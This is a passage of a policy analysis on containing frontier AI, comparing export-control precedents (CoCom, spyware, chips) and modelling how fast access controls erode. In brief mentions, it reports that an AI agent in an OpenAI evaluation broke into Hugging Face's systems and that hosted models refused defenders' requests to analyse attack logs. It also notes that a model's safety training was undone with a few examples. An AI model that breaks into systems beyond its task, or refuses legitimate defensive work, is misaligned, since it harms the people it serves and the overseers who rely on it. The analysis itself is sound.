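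The Soviet Union obtained Western computer designs, but years late. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's System/360 rather than keep developing their own designs. The first copies appeared in 1972, seven years after IBM began delivering the original. Copying saved design work and let Soviet users run IBM's software, but it also tied the industry to machines that IBM had already replaced. CoCom's export controls don't fully explain the delay, because Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable electronics and faced no competitive pressure to improve.

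The best-known leak began in 1982. Over two years, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Smoother, more precise propellers make less noise, so submarines that use them are harder to find. CoCom banned the sale of machine tools that could cut along three or more independent axes, and these could use nine. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* explains that both companies got approval from their own governments by understating what the equipment could do.

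American officials said the machines had greatly helped Soviet submarines avoid detection. The submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, so it is hard to know how much difference the machines made. Congress considered bills to punish the two companies. In a statement published by the Reagan Library (1987), the White House opposed the bills and blamed weak national controls, which only the allied governments could fix.

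The National Academies report that in 1985 CoCom's members tried to improve their export controls. They began to review their control lists continuously, focused on goods that smugglers diverted in transit, and sought help from countries outside the group. They also supported work on controlling exports of know-how. After the Cold War ended, the members no longer agreed on whom they were trying to hold back, and they closed the committee in March 1994.

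CoCom is the closest precedent for today's chip controls, since both restrict equipment that several allied countries make. However, the Jamestown Foundation points out that the Cold War controls worked better because the two blocs traded little with each other, whereas China is one of the chip industry's largest markets. Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in Malaysia, while a Soviet factory had to bring a Japanese milling machine into the country to use it.

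The amount that has to leak before controls fail also differs. Eight machines were enough to equip a propeller factory, but eight smuggled chips would contribute almost nothing to a frontier training run. Controls on compute can therefore work despite many small leaks, as long as the total stays small, whereas a single leak of a model's weights is enough to defeat controls on them.

### Commercial spyware

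Spyware companies sell governments the ability to break into phones and read their contents. The best known is NSO Group in Israel, which makes Pegasus. A spyware company mainly needs skilled people and a supply of undiscovered software flaws, so it can relocate more easily than a factory.

In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's much looser successor, added intrusion software to their control list. Israel and Cyprus, which both had spyware companies, weren't members, though Israel largely follows the list. The United States proposed its own version in 2015, but security researchers objected that it would also restrict the tools and information they used to find and report flaws, and a final version didn't take effect until 2022.

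The Atlantic Council mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid restrictions at home. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary to reach European customers. Founders and staff also reappeared at new companies when the old one attracted too much attention, and foreign investment made ownership hard to trace.

Some measures did hurt spyware companies. The United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, and that month the credit agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on its debts. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37. QuaDream reportedly closed in 2023, soon after Microsoft and the Canadian research group Citizen Lab exposed its methods. NSO survived, and American investors bought control of it in 2025. That October, a federal judge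 barred it from targeting WhatsApp, whose owner, Meta, had sued. Meta could act against NSO wherever NSO's customers were, because their attacks had to pass through WhatsApp's servers.

The Atlantic Council sees a parallel between spyware vendors and the Chinese companies that used American AI models through subsidiaries in Singapore. In both industries, rules that name particular companies and countries fall behind as corporate structures change. But the spyware sellers moved to escape the rules, while in the AI cases the customers do. A frontier developer could not easily relocate because it depends on huge data centres. Since customers have to go through its servers, its position is more like WhatsApp's than NSO's. The spyware comparison is more useful for resellers and small companies that build products on other developers' models.

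### What four cases can support

Klyman and Piliero mention a Cambridge study that lists 55 analogies for AI, and argue that none is complete. They suggest that governments should restrict what states do with AI instead of trying to contain the technology. In 2015, for example, the American and Chinese presidents agreed not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, although both countries kept the ability to do so. Klyman and Piliero also argue that it is nearly impossible to prevent the spread or misuse of a model once a developer makes it. That is true of published weights but too strong for hosted models, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed.

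Comparing the four outcomes can't prove what makes containment work. Nuclear weapons need scarce material, but they were also covered by a treaty, two superpowers wanted the same thing, and their first use was horrifying. None of this was true of encryption, so any of these factors could explain the difference. People also remember dramatic successes and failures better than ordinary delays. Robichaud includes jet engines among the 1940s inventions that spread throughout the world. Airlines everywhere use them, but only a few companies can build the most advanced ones, and no treaty was needed to limit production to those companies.

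Comparisons within a single case are more informative than comparisons between cases, because more of the background stays the same. The principles of the atomic bomb became public within months of Hiroshima, while bomb material remained scarce for decades. American law allowed the source code of the encryption program PGP to leave the country on paper but not on a disk, and the printed code was enough to reproduce the program abroad. CoCom's members shared a list of restricted exports, but milling machines on it reached the Soviet Union when national officials accepted a false description of them. These comparisons suggest that physical goods are easier to contain than information, provided the governments that license them check what is being exported.

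Frontier AI's chips are physical goods, and its published weights and methods are information. A hosted model is a service that keeps the information inside a building its owner controls. None of the four earlier technologies spread mainly as such a service, so they provide little guidance on how long a developer can sell a model's answers to the world without giving away the ability to produce them.

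## What decides which paradigm applies?

How well controls on frontier AI work depends on the input they restrict and the actor they target. Seven conditions probably explain most of the variation.

| Condition | Why it matters | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or copyable | Taking a chip leaves its owner without it, but copying a file leaves the original in place | Whether anyone can count the items and get a lost one back |
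| Tacit know-how | Someone with the instructions may still lack the skill | How often teams with full instructions fail |
| Concentrated supply | A government has only a few suppliers to supervise | The share of the largest suppliers, and how long a new one takes to enter |
| Falling cost | More actors can afford the same capability each year | The yearly fall in the cost of a fixed test score |
| Joint action by suppliers | A customer whom one supplier refuses can try another | Whether refused customers find service elsewhere |
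| Substitutes | A buyer can switch to something nearly as good | The premium buyers pay on the black market |
| The goal | Delaying one rival is easier than denying everyone | How many actors have to fail for the policy to succeed |

Nobody has tested the conditions on enough cases to say how much weight each deserves. Several come from theories about business and finance, which need some adjustment to fit AI.

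### Who owns what an innovation needs?

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why imitators often make more money from an invention than the inventor does. He argued that an invention is easy to copy if the knowledge behind it can be written down and the law protects it poorly. The profits then tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the factories, service networks and other things that the invention needs to be useful. Owning these assets matters most when they are specialised and hard to get, and gives little advantage if anyone can rent them.

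One of Teece's examples is the CT scanner. The British company EMI introduced it in the early 1970s, and its inventor later shared a Nobel Prize. But hospitals needed training and quick repairs, and competitors such as General Electric already had the staff to provide both, as well as the customers. EMI left the business within about eight years of entering the American market.

Model weights are extremely easy to copy, but the assets a developer needs to build the next model are scarce. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs the think tank's work on emerging risks, lists chips, compute, capital, talent and energy, and says no emerging power has all of them. A country can therefore download an excellent model and still have no prospect of becoming a frontier developer.

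Teece's theory also fits the finances of Chinese developers, most of whom give their best models away. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Free weights are only part of the explanation, since these companies also have fewer chips to serve paying customers.

But the theory is about who earns the returns, and a criminal group that uses a model to attack a hospital doesn't need a share of the AI market. For such a group, the complementary assets are whatever else it needs to turn a model's answers into harm. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, while breaking into a poorly defended network takes little more than a computer and a target. Controls on complementary assets should therefore work better against biological weapons than against hacking.

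### Networks with hubs

Many networks are easier to control than the word "network" suggests, because most of their traffic passes through a few hubs. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in "Weaponized Interdependence" that states can use these hubs against each other. New members of a network usually connect to whoever already has the most connections, so an open and apparently decentralised system can end up depending on a handful of companies.

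A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut others off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After 11 September 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. To do either, a state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority.

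The chip supply chain and access to closed models are both networks of this kind. CNAS (2026) argues that the American lead in AI infrastructure lets the US government influence where AI capabilities go and make access depend on American security interests. Anthropic can read suspicious requests and close the accounts that send them. But it can't do both for long, because a customer who loses an account may move to a reseller or a downloaded model, where Anthropic sees less or nothing.

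Whether a hub is a chokepoint depends on how hard it is to bypass, and its current traffic is a poor guide to that. Most people who download open models get them from Hugging Face, but they could share the same files in other ways if it closed. ASML handles far fewer transactions, but a chipmaker it refuses to supply has nowhere else to buy the most advanced lithography machines. That difficulty can also change. Farrell and Newman warned that states which exploit a hub encourage others to build around it, as China is trying to do with chips.

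Several hubs can control access only if they act together. Suppose a buyer approaches three suppliers, and each has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one serves the buyer is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With ten suppliers, it is 65%. If the suppliers shared what they knew, so that they all recognised the same buyers, the chance would stay near 10% however many suppliers there were.

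Business Standard's *Development dilemma* describes reports that the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun working together against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But they don't yet share rules on whom to serve. According to the Atlantic Council, Washington has gone back to letting each company decide which customers are a security risk. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a network of resellers that illegally sells customers in China access to the best American models.

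Shared defences may not be enough either. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the resulting models worse. A follower will still distil as long as it is much cheaper than doing the research.

### How a control can weaken while policy stays the same

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, uses an economic model to explain why controls on dangerous capabilities can fail even if governments never relax them. An actor acquires a capability when it is worth more to that actor than it costs to get:

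v > c(t),

where v is the actor's private value and c(t) is the cost at time t. After a frontier lab has demonstrated the capability, c falls as hardware gets cheaper, methods improve and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then want the capability and can afford it. The government is willing to tolerate only some of them, so it has to stop a growing number of others.

A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the cost starts at $100 million and falls by two thirds a year, which is about the low estimate for algorithmic progress. Ten trusted actors are willing to pay the initial price, and the number of willing actors triples each time the cost falls by two thirds. Stopping each untrusted actor costs the government $1 million a year, and its enforcement budget grows by 20% a year.

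| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors willing to pay | Actors to stop | Cost of enforcement | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | 0 | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | 30 | 20 | $20 million | $120 million |
| 2 | $11 million | 90 | 80 | $80 million | $144 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | 270 | 260 | $260 million | $173 million |

The budget runs out after about two years and seven months. If export controls doubled the cost of acquiring the capability, half as many actors would want it at any given time, and the budget would last about nine months longer. Sytsma similarly concludes that export controls and rules on cloud access affect actors who are unsure whether the capability is worth its price, and that these measures gain a limited amount of time.

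A different method of enforcement would do more. If the government could screen everyone at a hub for a fixed $100 million a year, however many actors there were, its budget would always be large enough. Sytsma recommends investing in methods whose costs rise slowly with the number of actors, and screening at a hub is one such method.

Sytsma concludes that a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. The example illustrates this idea but doesn't reproduce Sytsma's equations or list of conditions. In it, the regime fails because the number of willing actors keeps growing, each extra one adds to the cost of enforcement, and the budget doesn't keep up. A government can do little about the growing number of actors when cheaper hardware and published research are driving it, but it can choose how to enforce the rules and how much to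 spend.

Sytsma advises using the extra time to build defences and to control the inputs that turn a capability into a particular harm, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models become widely available. This is Teece's point about complementary assets, applied to misuse. Institutions may therefore be able to prevent the damage even if they fail to contain a model.

The number of people who want a capability also depends on their alternatives. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) divides access into channels that society can monitor and channels that it can't, and examines how users respond when policy makes one channel harder or more expensive to use than the other. Suppose 80 of every 100 users rely on a hosted model and 20 run a downloaded one. If strict identity checks drive ten people from the hosted model to the download, unmonitored use grows by half. If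 restrictions on chips make the download more expensive to run, some people may switch to the hosted model. Policies of this kind can therefore reduce uncontrolled spread, have little effect on it or make it worse.

Gomes thinks that restricting AI tools without offering a good permitted alternative usually makes unauthorised use worse, and cites a 2025 survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that people evade workplace rules when an alternative is easy to reach, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would set up their own servers.

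### A rival state or every small group

How fast the cost falls matters much more for some goals than for others. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes controls on an absolute level of capability from controls on relative performance. A government that wanted to stop everyone from building a model as good as GPT-3 would already have failed, since by early 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 used. A ban would eventually have to cover individual citizens. To keep its own companies ahead of a rival, a government only has to restrict whatever is currently needed to build frontier models.

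The frontier itself is also getting more expensive. Leicht, in *cut off*, expects models as good as today's Mythos to become very cheap, but Mythos's successor to cost more than Mythos did. He thinks countries that compete with each other, or defend themselves against capable attackers, need the best model, not just a good one. If he is right, falling costs give small groups access to dangerous capabilities but don't solve the problem for a state that is short of chips.

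The two goals also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. Chip controls can slow a rival state despite a good deal of smuggling, but an effort to keep a weapon from every small group fails if even one group gets it. If 1,000 groups each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past the controls in a year, and their chances are independent, the probability that the controls stop all of them that year is only 37%.

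*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore recommends deterring rival states from pursuing destabilising AI projects, partly through the threat of sabotage, and keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists by tracking chips, protecting weights and limiting what models will do for users. It argues that none of these defences would be enough against terrorists on its own. Kembery suggests that if AI spreads to many small actors, climate change becomes a better comparison than the nuclear bomb, because the harm would build up from many people's separate decisions.

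Deterrence works less well against small groups than against states. A state has territory and industries that an opponent can threaten, while a small group may have neither, or nobody may know who it is.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Keeping a model from attackers also keeps it from most of the people who would use it for defence. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks whether sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and large criminal organisations, find an adequate substitute before the many small defenders who maintain software or protect a company's network. The adversaries can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through a middleman. Small defenders often can't do these things, or wouldn't break the law to do them.

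Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the expected gain in capability for that group after t years is

q × e^(−λt),

where q is how useful the model is to it. In his baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After one year of restriction, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute anyway. For equally useful capabilities, publication would therefore add 39 percentage points of access for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

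Commey weakens this apparent case for publication by adding a third group, opportunistic attackers, who have few resources and would use a model only if it were easy to get. They have almost no substitutes when a model is restricted, so publication gives them nearly its full capability. Withholding a model may do little against a rival state that would soon have an equivalent, but it may still keep the model from thousands of less capable attackers. If the state already has an equivalent, only the harm prevented from other attackers can justify restriction.

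Commey shows that if adversaries get five times as much use out of a model as defenders do, publishing it can help adversaries more, even though they would have found a substitute sooner.

A developer can try to help defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start is useful only if the selected defenders have installed their protection before the adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes the model. If defenders finish at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the probability is

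μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average to install protection, and gives a one-year window a 70% chance of success. If adversaries needed only six and a half months on average, similar to the current lag of Chinese models, the chance would fall to about 57%. In one of his less favourable cases, defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then has an 11% chance of success, and an unlimited window would barely improve it.

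*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* adds that an attacker may react to the window. In its model, an attacker who expects a bank to repair its systems hurries to strike first. As a result, making the bank liable for more of the damage can sometimes cost more in extra defence than it saves in expected harm.

Commey compared overall policies by running his model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was the best policy in 44% of them, a window for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures are shares of the combinations he tested, not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of combinations when he allowed a wider range of assumptions, and in 8% with a narrower range. The most useful result is that whether controlled access was best depended more on the assumption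 about opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries found a substitute. It was best in 38% of cases in the highest quarter of the range for misuse and 2.5% in the lowest, compared with 25% in the quarter with the slowest substitution and 13% in the fastest.

So the argument about openness depends more on small attackers than on rival states, although rival states get most of the attention. It also depends on whether safeguards in published weights prevent misuse. Commey's baseline assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, which seems optimistic. Gomes cites researchers who undid the safety training of a hosted OpenAI model with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Once one person does this to an open model, they can post the result for everyone else to use.

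Commey's model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, both often get the same substitute on the same day, when another developer publishes a comparable model. The adversaries' advantage then lasts only until defenders start using the substitute.

In one real case, a restriction hampered defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The response team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but it tried commercial models and they refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Commey warns against drawing strong conclusions from this case, since nobody knows how often hosted models refuse such requests or how much GLM-5.2 helped. Hugging Face recommended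 keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open model in reserve.

### Hardware that governments can divide and models that leak

According to a commentary in Caixin Global, each paradigm describes a different layer of the technology. A few countries control the machines and chips, so hardware can split into an American and a Chinese system. Models can't split in the same way, because anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek and distillation is hard to detect. The commentary predicts that hardware will split while software keeps spreading between the two sides. It calls this the worst of both worlds, because everyone pays for duplicate factories and standards without getting the security meant to justify them.

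The layered view explains why export controls have left China short of chips while Chinese models have stayed about six months behind. It also avoids the mistake of asking whether "AI" as a whole can be contained. But it wrongly treats the layers as independent. Models need hardware to run, so controlling hardware also limits what people can do with leaked models.

How much a lack of compute limits those who obtain a model depends on who they are. A rival state could run the model, but it would have to divide its chips between that and its other work. At Epoch AI's seven-to-one ratio of US to Chinese compute, the United States could run seven copies for each Chinese one if both used the same share of their compute. That advantage could decide a contest in which millions of copies do research or look for software flaws. It would matter much less if the rival state needed the model for one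 carefully planned attack.

Many countries have hardly any suitable chips. Gomes cites a 2024 study which found that only 30 countries had public cloud data centres with AI chips, and that China and the United States together had nearly as many of these cloud regions as the rest of the world combined. Even when a large model's weights are public, many people may be unable to run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it opened hosted access, but Commey reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run the model. The larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models runs on one.

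A small group can rent the hardware, though. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $4,600 a day. Paying a company that already hosts the model would cost even less. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. Compute is hardly a barrier for a small group if the model is public and many companies offer it.

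No legitimate company would offer stolen weights to the public, so the thief would have to own enough chips to run them or find a cloud provider that didn't check what its customers were running. Governments therefore have some control after a theft that they don't have after weights are published.

Compute also becomes less of a limit each year. According to figures Gomes cites, the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in about two years, and Epoch AI found yearly falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold depending on the task. Gomes wants future chips to be able to prove what they are running, so that governments could allow open models and still supervise dangerous uses. Chips already in use can't do this, and the feature would raise serious privacy questions. If it worked, hardware would become a hub for controlling software as well.

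### Applying the conditions

The table applies the conditions to four things a government or company might try to control. "Evidence" means the effect has shown up in data or documented cases, and "judgement" means it follows from the conditions but nobody has measured it.

| Control on | Against | Conditions that matter most | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Rival state | Physical, few suppliers, weaker substitutes | Slows it without stopping it | Evidence for the shortage, judgement on the length of the delay |
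| Advanced chips | Small group | Rented chips as a substitute | Prevents training a frontier model, but not running one | Judgement |
| Closed-model access | Rival state | Copyable answers, suppliers with different rules | Makes distillation slower and more expensive | Evidence that labs get around it, judgement on how much it costs them |
| Closed-model access | Small group | One supplier that can monitor users | Strong until a similar open model appears | Judgement |
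| Published weights | Rival state | Copyable, no way to recall them | None | Evidence |
| Published weights | Small group | Copyable, falling cost of running them | Little, except for the largest models | Evidence for copying, judgement on hardware |
| Expert staff | Rival state | Tacit know-how, but a large supply of its own | Small, and may backfire | Evidence on where people work, judgement on what they know |
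| Expert staff | Small group | Tacit know-how | Hinders training, with little effect on use | Judgement |

The entries for small groups rest mostly on judgement because outsiders are unlikely to find out when a control works, such as when a group gives up on an attack after a hosted model refuses to help. Failures of control sometimes become public, as with the attacks that hackers carried out using DeepSeek's model, but nobody can calculate the controls' success rate without knowing how many groups tried and failed.

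The first row is the most disputed. An essay in Lawfare argues that the gap with China narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls, while 80,000 Hours says China has stayed so close because of American chips and models. Both sides can agree on the conditions that chips are physical and that few companies make them. They disagree about substitutes, particularly whether Chinese labs would still keep up if they lost both rented chips and distillation. The rule on renting chips is too new to settle that.

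Several entries in the table also depend on one another. A closed developer can keep a dangerous capability from small groups only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that has it. At the lag that AISI measured for cyber tasks, this takes four to seven months, and the entry then changes from closed-model access to published weights. The American developer can't prevent that by tightening its own rules. Moonshot, Z.ai or another follower first has to reach the same level, which chip controls and defences against distillation may delay, and then that company and the Chinese government have to decide to release the weights. If China's draft export list became a real barrier to publication, American controls on closed models would protect against small groups for longer, even if Chinese labs caught up just as fast.
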